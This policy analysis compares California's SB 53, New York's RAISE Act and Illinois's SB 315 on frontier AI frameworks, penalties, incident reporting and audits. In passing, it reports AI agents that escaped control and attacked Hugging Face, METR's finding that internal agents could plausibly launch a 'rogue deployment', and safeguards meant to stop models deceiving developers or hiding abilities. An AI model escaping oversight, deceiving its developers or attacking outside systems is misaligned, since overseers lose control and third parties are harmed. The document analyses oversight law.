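SB 53 makes a large developer's own promises legally binding. The developer decides which dangers to test for, what results would concern it and how it would respond. Once it publishes those decisions, the attorney general can sue the developer for ignoring them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of the act codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

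According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI published a safety policy in August 2025, the month before Newsom signed SB 53, and soon broke it when it released the model Grok Code Fast 1. A watchdog, AI Lab Watch, noticed the discrepancy, but SB 53 was not yet in force. Today, a large frontier developer that broke its framework for a frontier model would risk a penalty under the act.

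But the act also gives companies a reason to make weaker, vaguer promises in their frameworks. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One has promised that outside experts will approve its safeguards before it releases any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. The other has promised to consider all relevant evidence. If both release their models without consulting anyone, only the company with the stricter framework has broken the law.

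Publicity counters this to some extent, since rivals, journalists and customers can compare the documents. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification, but the act does not define what counts as a good one. It also allows 30 days for publication, so a company could apparently drop a safeguard just before a release and explain the change afterwards.

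### The deterrent value of a $1 million penalty

The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. For the leading developers, that share is far smaller. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. On that figure, the maximum is about 0.0015 per cent of revenue.

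Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.25 billion a week. If skipping a promised test let it release a model a week earlier, and this raised that week's revenue by 1 per cent, it would gain $12.5 million. The attorney general would have to prove 13 violations and win the maximum fine for each to cancel that gain. If the company thought it had an even chance of escaping detection, fines for 13 violations would not be enough to deter it.

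The act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a month without a promised safeguard as one violation or as 30. Even $30 million would be less than 0.05 per cent of that company's revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of at least $10 million for a first violation, but it required harm or an imminent threat, which SB 53 does not. According to the text in AGORA, small frontier developers face no civil penalty under the act, even if they conceal an incident that they had a duty to report.

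These sums leave out the damage to a company's reputation if a court found that it had lied about safety. That damage could easily cost more than the fine, especially for a company that sells to banks and governments, but it would occur only if someone discovered the lie and the attorney general chose to sue.

SB 53 also leaves other state laws in place, and Attorney General Rob Bonta used two of them when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the escaped agents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law and requested $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times as large. But the lawsuit also seeks two remedies that SB 53's penalty clause doesn't offer. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices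 and give up profits, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### The record since January 2026

In its findings for SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all provided consistent or sufficient reporting. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sorts models into risk categories and sets safeguards for each, and xAI had its policy of August 2025.

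The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its framework required for such models. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

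OpenAI denied any violation. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Tests and the judgement of its own experts had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

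SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, so even if OpenAI's reading was sincere, a clarification in another document cannot excuse a breach of what the framework already required. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked autonomy, but the act does not require such proof, so this would matter only if OpenAI's framework had promised it. A court would have to settle what OpenAI promised in the ambiguous text it wrote.

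Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and he appears not to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company yet. His office has tried to prepare for such cases, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Their work will be harder because the act gives neither his office nor Cal OES a new power to inspect a developer's systems.

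Cal OES has disclosed very little. Its web page on the act, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk. In August 2026 the page did not list the number of reports or describe any incidents. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general may choose to send them to the governor and the legislature, but must first weigh any risk to trade secrets or security.

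This secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since an incident report might describe a flaw that other attackers could use. But it means nobody outside government can tell whether Cal OES has received dozens of reports or none. From January 1, 2027, the agency must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report may still reveal little if there were only one or two incidents.

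### The missing minimum and the lost audits

Critics of SB 53 have focused on its lack of a minimum standard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the act "basically" requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was criticizing OpenAI, which he thought had failed to meet an easy requirement, but his description of the act is fair. A large developer whose framework addressed all ten subjects with weak safeguards would comply if it followed them and reported honestly.

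Earlier versions of SB 53 were more demanding. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. CSIS notes that legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

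The loss of the audits probably matters more than the size of the fines. A penalty for breaking a framework will deter little if nobody outside the company can see whether it complies. SB 53 relies on whistleblowers and on watchdogs who compare public documents, as the Midas Project did. Watchdogs can spot a contradiction between a framework and a system card, but they cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run. Illinois later required outside audits.

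Others think the act already goes too far. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance costs. The act lets developers redact their reports, which addresses much of the concern about secrets. On cost, only large developers must publish the detailed reports, and most of them already published something similar.

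### The case for transparency first

SB 53 has support from people who usually distrust regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes SB 53 as a better first step than SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiments while giving the state the data it needs to respond to risks. Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, which fiercely attacks some of California's other AI laws, calls this one "in-many-ways-good". Their approval probably reflects both the act's good design and how little it requires of companies.

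Their best argument is that legislators do not yet know what to require. If California had required a particular biological test in 2025, companies might now be spending money on a test that their models had outgrown. A company can revise its framework within weeks, while amending a statute usually takes months. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the act as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", much as the expert report had recommended. After several years of frameworks and incident reports, a legislature could require the safeguards that work.

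This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it does not justify everything that SB 53 leaves out. Neither a duty to report stolen weights nor SB 1047's flexible duty of reasonable care would go out of date as models improved. The argument also depends on the act generating evidence. The published frameworks and system cards do provide evidence, but the act's definition of an incident usually requires an injury, so it will exclude most of the near misses that legislators could learn from, as aviation regulators learn from near collisions.

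By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the act's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt the recommendations. The requirement does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which seem to need revision more.

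One proposal for a stricter law came from OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August 2026 the company asked for a requirement to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development. The request came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

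Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, said that such rules could act as a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He accepted that the protections might still be necessary. The moat would be a serious problem if California imposed the new duties on every frontier developer, but much less so if it kept the $500 million threshold, since OpenAI's largest rivals can afford monitoring.

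OpenAI's proposal would fix a defect in SB 53, though the company's motives may well be mixed. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, and the law does not explicitly require developers to look for incidents. A company that monitors its models closely will therefore find more incidents to report than a careless company, which may never discover its own.

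## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Safety Measures Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Most of the text of the rewritten version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes from SB 53. Illinois used much of the same text in 2026 and added outside audits.

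### What New York gave up

New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Mondaq, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text. The original was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so on paper the stricter version seems to have been in force for eight days.

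The amendment removed the bill's central prohibition. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill would have barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Under the amended act, a developer that finds such a risk may still release the model if its own framework allows the release and the developer describes the risk honestly.

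Hochul had a point that the standard was too vague, since a company could not have known in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. Legislators deleted the standard, but they could instead have listed the factors for a court to weigh, as SB 1047 did.

Amendments to the RAISE Act cut its maximum penalties by 90 per cent. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the new limits as $1 million and $3 million. The maximum for four violations would have been $100 million under the June bill. It is now $10 million in New York, compared with $4 million in California. The June bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order a company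 to stop a violation, but the amended penalty section mentions only monetary penalties.

The amended act also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, a less obvious change that may matter more in practice than the loss of the ban on unreasonable risk. According to Willkie's summary, the June bill defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of one. The earlier Senate print listed the theft of model weights, the critical failure of a company's controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Neither version required that anyone be hurt. The amended act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, under which stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The ban would probably have led to few lawsuits, because the attorney general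 would have had to prove a danger that had not yet materialised, but the state would have received a report whenever a near miss happened.

The state also lost a way to see what companies withhold from the public. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original act gave the attorney general access to unredacted safety plans. The amended act requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not expressly entitle any official to read it.

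The amendment also changed which companies the law covers. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the June bill applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. The final act uses California's revenue test for the heaviest duties. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and spent $300 million on training, but had almost no sales, would count as a large developer under the June bill but not under the final act.

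The June bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. If distilling a frontier model cost more than $5 million, the smaller model counted as a frontier model too. The amended act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could distill a dangerous model into a cheaper one that falls outside the law. Unfortunately, New York dropped one of the few provisions in any state bill that addressed Newsom's objection about small models.

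The law became broader in two ways. The number of deaths or serious injuries that defines a catastrophe fell from 100 or more to more than 50. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must now also publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, though only large developers face the penalties of $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its exemption for academic research at universities in the state.

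### A regulator paid for by the companies

New York went further than California, which assigned its reports to an emergency agency but gave no one the power to write new rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the March amendment, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports, maintains a public list of large developers and may adopt regulations.

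The office's power to make rules is the main advantage New York's law has over California's. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are reporting what happened after an incident and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. In California, the legislature would have to pass a bill to add such a duty.

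It is less clear whether the office could restore the reporting requirement the amendment removed. It can't change the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it might require developers to report stolen weights under a different category. A developer would probably argue that the legislature chose to require reports only when someone was hurt and that an agency cannot overrule that choice. The office could answer that the act's broad terms allow it to require additional reporting, and either argument might succeed.

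A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. The act does not let the office refuse a complete statement, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing.

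After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year of fines would total $365,000, or about three minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. The attorney general could probably seek the larger penalties as well, since they apply to a large developer that fails to transmit a required document.

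The act divides the office's costs among large developers in "pro rata shares" but does not specify whether the shares are based on revenue or some other measure. If the office cost $6 million a year and 12 companies split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000. That is a small sum for any of them, and the money could pay for technical staff, which few state agencies have.

The office has to be partly running before the law takes effect. To keep operating lawfully in New York on January 1, a large developer needs a form to file and an amount to pay, and the act leaves both to the state. The act also requires a channel for incident reports and a confidential one for summaries of risk from internal use. But the office's power to adopt regulations takes effect on the same day as the developers' duties. DFS can hire staff and draft rules before then, though companies may have to make their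 first filings before the regulations are settled.

### The 72-hour report

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The act is also more precise about when the time starts, which is when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has.

Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On Monday morning the developer's engineers find logs that link the agent to the failure, but its lawyers want two weeks to confirm the connection. In New York the developer must report by Thursday morning, because the logs already support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In California it has 15 days from the day it discovered the incident, and it might argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers finished.

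An early report will often be incomplete or wrong, so the act lets the developer file an amended one. New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger.

The office must review each report from a developer and consider whether to pass it to the attorney general. The reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the office will not start publishing combined, anonymised information about them until January 2028. As in California, a developer may follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, but it must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government.

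The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* claims "key additional protections" over California's law, and mentions the new office first. The claim is fair about the office and the deadline. New York also asks a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, where California asks only how it "approaches" them. That might make it harder to comply with vague promises, if a court gives the wording any weight. But New York's act, unlike California's, doesn't protect whistleblowers. The earlier Senate print had a section protecting them, which covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees.

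### Illinois's Safety Measures Act

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Law firms disagree about when Governor JB Pritzker signed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives July 6, 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives July 7. The Daily Herald reported that he signed it on a Monday, which was July 6.

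The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the act in consultation with the attorney general. Developers must report incidents to both within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in the other two states. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold.

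Illinois's penalties match New York's amended limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Large developers must file a disclosure statement like New York's, but they must renew it every year. They must also pay a share of the agency's costs. Unlike New York, Illinois did not give its regulator a general power to add reporting duties.

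The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk at $1 billion, the same as in California and New York. At least one news report put the threshold at $1 million, an amount that a single theft from a medium-sized company can exceed.

Illinois protects whistleblowers better than the other two states. SB 315 amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of any violation of the new law, and that act already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who does not work on safety is therefore protected in Illinois when she reports a dangerous model to the government or to her supervisor. In California, she would have to rely on a general law that covers danger less well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*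 credits Illinois with adding an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates to the employee who made the report, but California's SB 53 already requires both.

The act also stops cities from regulating frontier models, so Chicago could not pass its own version of SB 1047. The restriction does not mention other kinds of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

### Which Illinois duties begin in 2027

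Law firms have given conflicting advice about when developers' duties under the Illinois act begin. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts "many substantive compliance obligations" in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine lists transparency reports and incident reports among the duties that begin on January 1, 2028, but its summary of key points gives that date only for the framework and the audits.

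Illinois's Safety Measures Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of the developers' duties start later. Illinois does not require large developers to publish a framework until January 1, 2028. They must also hire an auditor starting on that date, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Everything else begins in 2027, including transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk, disclosure statements, whistleblower protection and the ban on misleading statements.

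In 2027 a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not yet require it to have a framework. A company without one could say it had nothing to summarise. This will seldom matter, because large developers covered by California's SB 53 have had to publish a framework since January 2026. It is less clear whether Illinois could punish a company in 2027 for breaking its California framework. The duty to comply with a framework starts in 2028, but the penalty clause covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and has no separate start date. The attorney general might seek a penalty, but the company would have a decent defence.

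The main differences between the three laws are in administration and timing:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives reports | Cal OES | New office in DFS | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
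| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

### Why the laws match

The three states' laws are similar largely for practical reasons. A legislature that copies an existing law gets definitions that lawyers have already studied and companies have accepted. A developer can also write one framework and one transparency report for all three states, which weakens the complaint that state laws create a patchwork. Hochul's amendment brought New York's law into line with California's, and by the time Illinois acted, it had an obvious text to copy.

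Pritzker also gave a political reason. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said before signing the bill, according to the Daily Herald. The newspaper described SB 315 as part of a push for a state-driven national framework.

OpenAI has used the phrase "reverse federalism" for the idea that states can create a national standard by passing matching laws, which Congress could later adopt. The idea suits OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 partly because it feared a patchwork of state laws. It also gives the company a reason to resist any state that wants stricter rules than the others.

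Davis Wright Tremaine similarly says that the three laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", since developers offer the same models in these states and everywhere else. Mondaq, writing before Illinois acted, called New York's law "another unique state standard". The first description seems more accurate, because the laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost identically, and a company that meets the strictest deadline will meet the others. A company that has told New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California.

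But this standard has gaps that a federal law would not have. New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It might not cover a model that a company trains in California and, before any release, uses only there. Residents of the other 47 states may benefit from the published frameworks, but their attorneys general cannot enforce these three laws. The laws may also diverge, since officials in each state will recommend changes on different schedules, starting with California in January 2027.

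A more serious objection is that all three laws now share the gaps in SB 53's definitions because they share its text. For example, the definitions leave out thefts of model weights that hurt nobody and cyberattacks that a human directs. When California made these choices, New York's June bill would still have collected near misses, and lawmakers might have learned something by comparing the two states. Hochul's amendment removed that difference before they could.

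Defenders of the shared text could reply that a modest law in three states is worth more than an ambitious one that a governor vetoes, and New York's experience partly supports them. They could also say that using the same definition makes the states' data easier to compare. That benefit will be limited, because readers could not tell whether the same incident appears in all three states' anonymised totals.

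A common text is also easier to correct than three unrelated ones. *The Frontier Act*, the leading House bill, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, copies the states' list of critical safety incidents but counts unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even when they cause no death or injury. A developer would therefore have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody had yet used them. States could make the same change by deleting a few words from each definition.

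### Bills in other states

Some legislators began work before SB 53 became the model. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in June 2025, would require large developers to publish safety protocols and hire outside auditors every year. Massachusetts legislators have also introduced a frontier AI bill, while Utah's HB 286 failed. A state that starts now doesn't need to draft new definitions, and it can choose among California's enforcement through existing agencies, New York's specialised office and Illinois's audits.

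## Independent audits in Illinois and California

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes this as a first for a US state AI law. California dropped audits from SB 53, and in September 2026 it passed two laws that set rules for AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

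### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit covers only one section of the Illinois act. That section requires a company to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of risk from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. An auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

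The Illinois act requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that regularly brings in AI researchers could therefore qualify. The act gives the state no say in which auditor a company chooses.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. However, the company can hire a different auditor the following year if it dislikes the report. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the company other services, or the auditor's staff from taking jobs at the company, though a court might read "financial interest" broadly enough to cover some of these cases.

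The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The act does not mention staff interviews or direct use of the models, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue for it.

The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied". It must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must disclose its methods, the information it reviewed, the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest they had.

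The act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose a company kept 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework but released a model without the promised test of whether it could help with biological weapons. One auditor might conclude that the company substantially complied, while another might think the missing test mattered more than the other 39 commitments combined. The second view fits the purpose of the act better. But both auditors should list the missing test as a material deviation, because readers would learn more from that entry than from the overall verdict.

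Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices may ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. The company must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

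A company that does not get an audit faces the act's usual penalties. A bad audit result carries no separate penalty, but the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, and an auditor's signed account of the breach would be strong evidence.

### How a dangerous model could pass

The Illinois auditor must check whether a company kept its promises. Finding out whether a model is dangerous requires a model evaluation, in which testers try to get harmful help or behaviour from the model and measure how far they succeed.

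Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model on 200 written virology questions before release, and to add extra safeguards to any model that answers more than 80 per cent correctly. A new model scores 74 per cent. The company records the score, publishes it and releases the model without the safeguards. The auditor checks the records and correctly reports that the company complied.

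An evaluator then gives the same model a web browser and asks it to help someone with no laboratory training grow a dangerous virus. The model finds the relevant papers and corrects the person's mistakes. The company's test missed this ability because the model had to answer from memory. The company has still passed its audit, although its model would fail a sensible evaluation.

A company can also violate its framework without putting anyone in danger, for example by skipping a promised test on a harmless model.

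The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published an evaluation of several companies in May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information, including how the companies used those models. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. A compliance auditor might never discover this, because a company can fully comply with a weak plan for managing internal risk.

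Some proposals would have outside reviewers assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a federal discussion draft that would do this. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would have evaluators publish any disagreement with the company's own estimate of the risk.

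Illinois gives auditors the easier job of comparing a company's conduct with a written document, so they do not have to decide how much danger is acceptable. This is more than watchdogs can do from outside, but it leaves the main weakness of SB 53 in place because the company still writes the document.

### California's recognised verifiers

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a procedure for California to recognize independent verification organizations. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop application rules and criteria (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives that date as the deadline for certifying the organizations, but the act sets no date for the first recognition.

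An applicant must show its qualifications and name the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI model's risks, has enough technical experts and is free from the control of the company it assesses. A recognized organization may accept market-rate fees from that company, but the terms may not depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organizations, for example over conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses.

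The act expressly says that no developer has to hire a recognised organization or undergo an audit. California's proposals of November 2026 would require oversight by state-licensed bodies.

A developer that volunteers gets only a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway, and the audit could help the plaintiff if it listed weak safeguards that the company never fixed. It is also unclear which audits will count. The agency must identify existing standards when it develops its criteria, but the final act does not require it to adopt any for audits.

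### The lost liability shield

Legislators turned SB 813, originally a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, into a plan for AI. That version offered developers much more than the final act does. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short.

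At first, a certificate would have given the developer an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage. A company that proves an affirmative defence can win even if everything the plaintiff says is true. Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence.

If a certified model sent a wrong instruction to a factory machine and a worker lost a hand, the certificate could have defeated her claim against the developer outright under the first AI version. Under the second, she could have won by proving that the developer was careless. Negligence plaintiffs generally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed fewer cases than it seems. Under the final act, a court can weigh the audit alongside other evidence.

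The shield would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. But it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier, and people hurt by a certifier's mistake might have gone without compensation. Legislators were right to remove it, but without it developers have little reason to use SB 813 unless customers or insurers start asking for audits.

A later version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced one for companies that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity. The final act omits the commission and the two-level standards, and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing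 companies.

### A registry with few entry requirements

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A group that only tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon would probably not have to register. Under SB 53, frontier developers will deal with registered auditors only if they choose to.

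To register, an auditor must list its certifications, the California laws under which it works and the standards it applies, and describe its services in up to 500 words. The act does not require an exam or an agency review of the applicant's competence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem.

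California's independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. Auditors may not check systems they helped to build. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not look for a job at the company until their part is over. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job there for another 12 months, but the final act does not. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

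The auditor must give the company a report that explains any deficiencies and any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. AB 1405 does not require the company to publish this report, or the auditor to send it to the state.

### Too few auditors and no agreed tests

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee, however, concluded from the same facts that audit requirements kept failing in California because nobody had settled who could audit and by what standards. The two bills were meant to settle those questions.

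There are few qualified auditors today, but there will not be many more until companies have a reason to hire them, which Illinois has created by requiring audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the AI safety community would have about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before the audits begin. That is little time to train people in a new profession, and California's registry may not open until a year after Illinois's audits start.

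The cost of registration could make the shortage worse. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, reported an estimate that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a small nonprofit. The agency should probably charge less than the full cost, which the act allows.

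The amount of work is another problem for auditors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its own employees. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people could still check a few important claims thoroughly, but they couldn't review the whole company.

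Auditors also need money for computing. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, according to The Next Web. OpenAI provided this access for free. METR relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack, and that model might have overlooked faults the two shared.

The lack of agreed tests is harder to fix than the lack of people. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these come from financial auditing and do not cover how to judge a test for bioweapons. AB 1405 calls for widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both California bills, wanted independent experts to set the standards, but experts may not yet agree on them.

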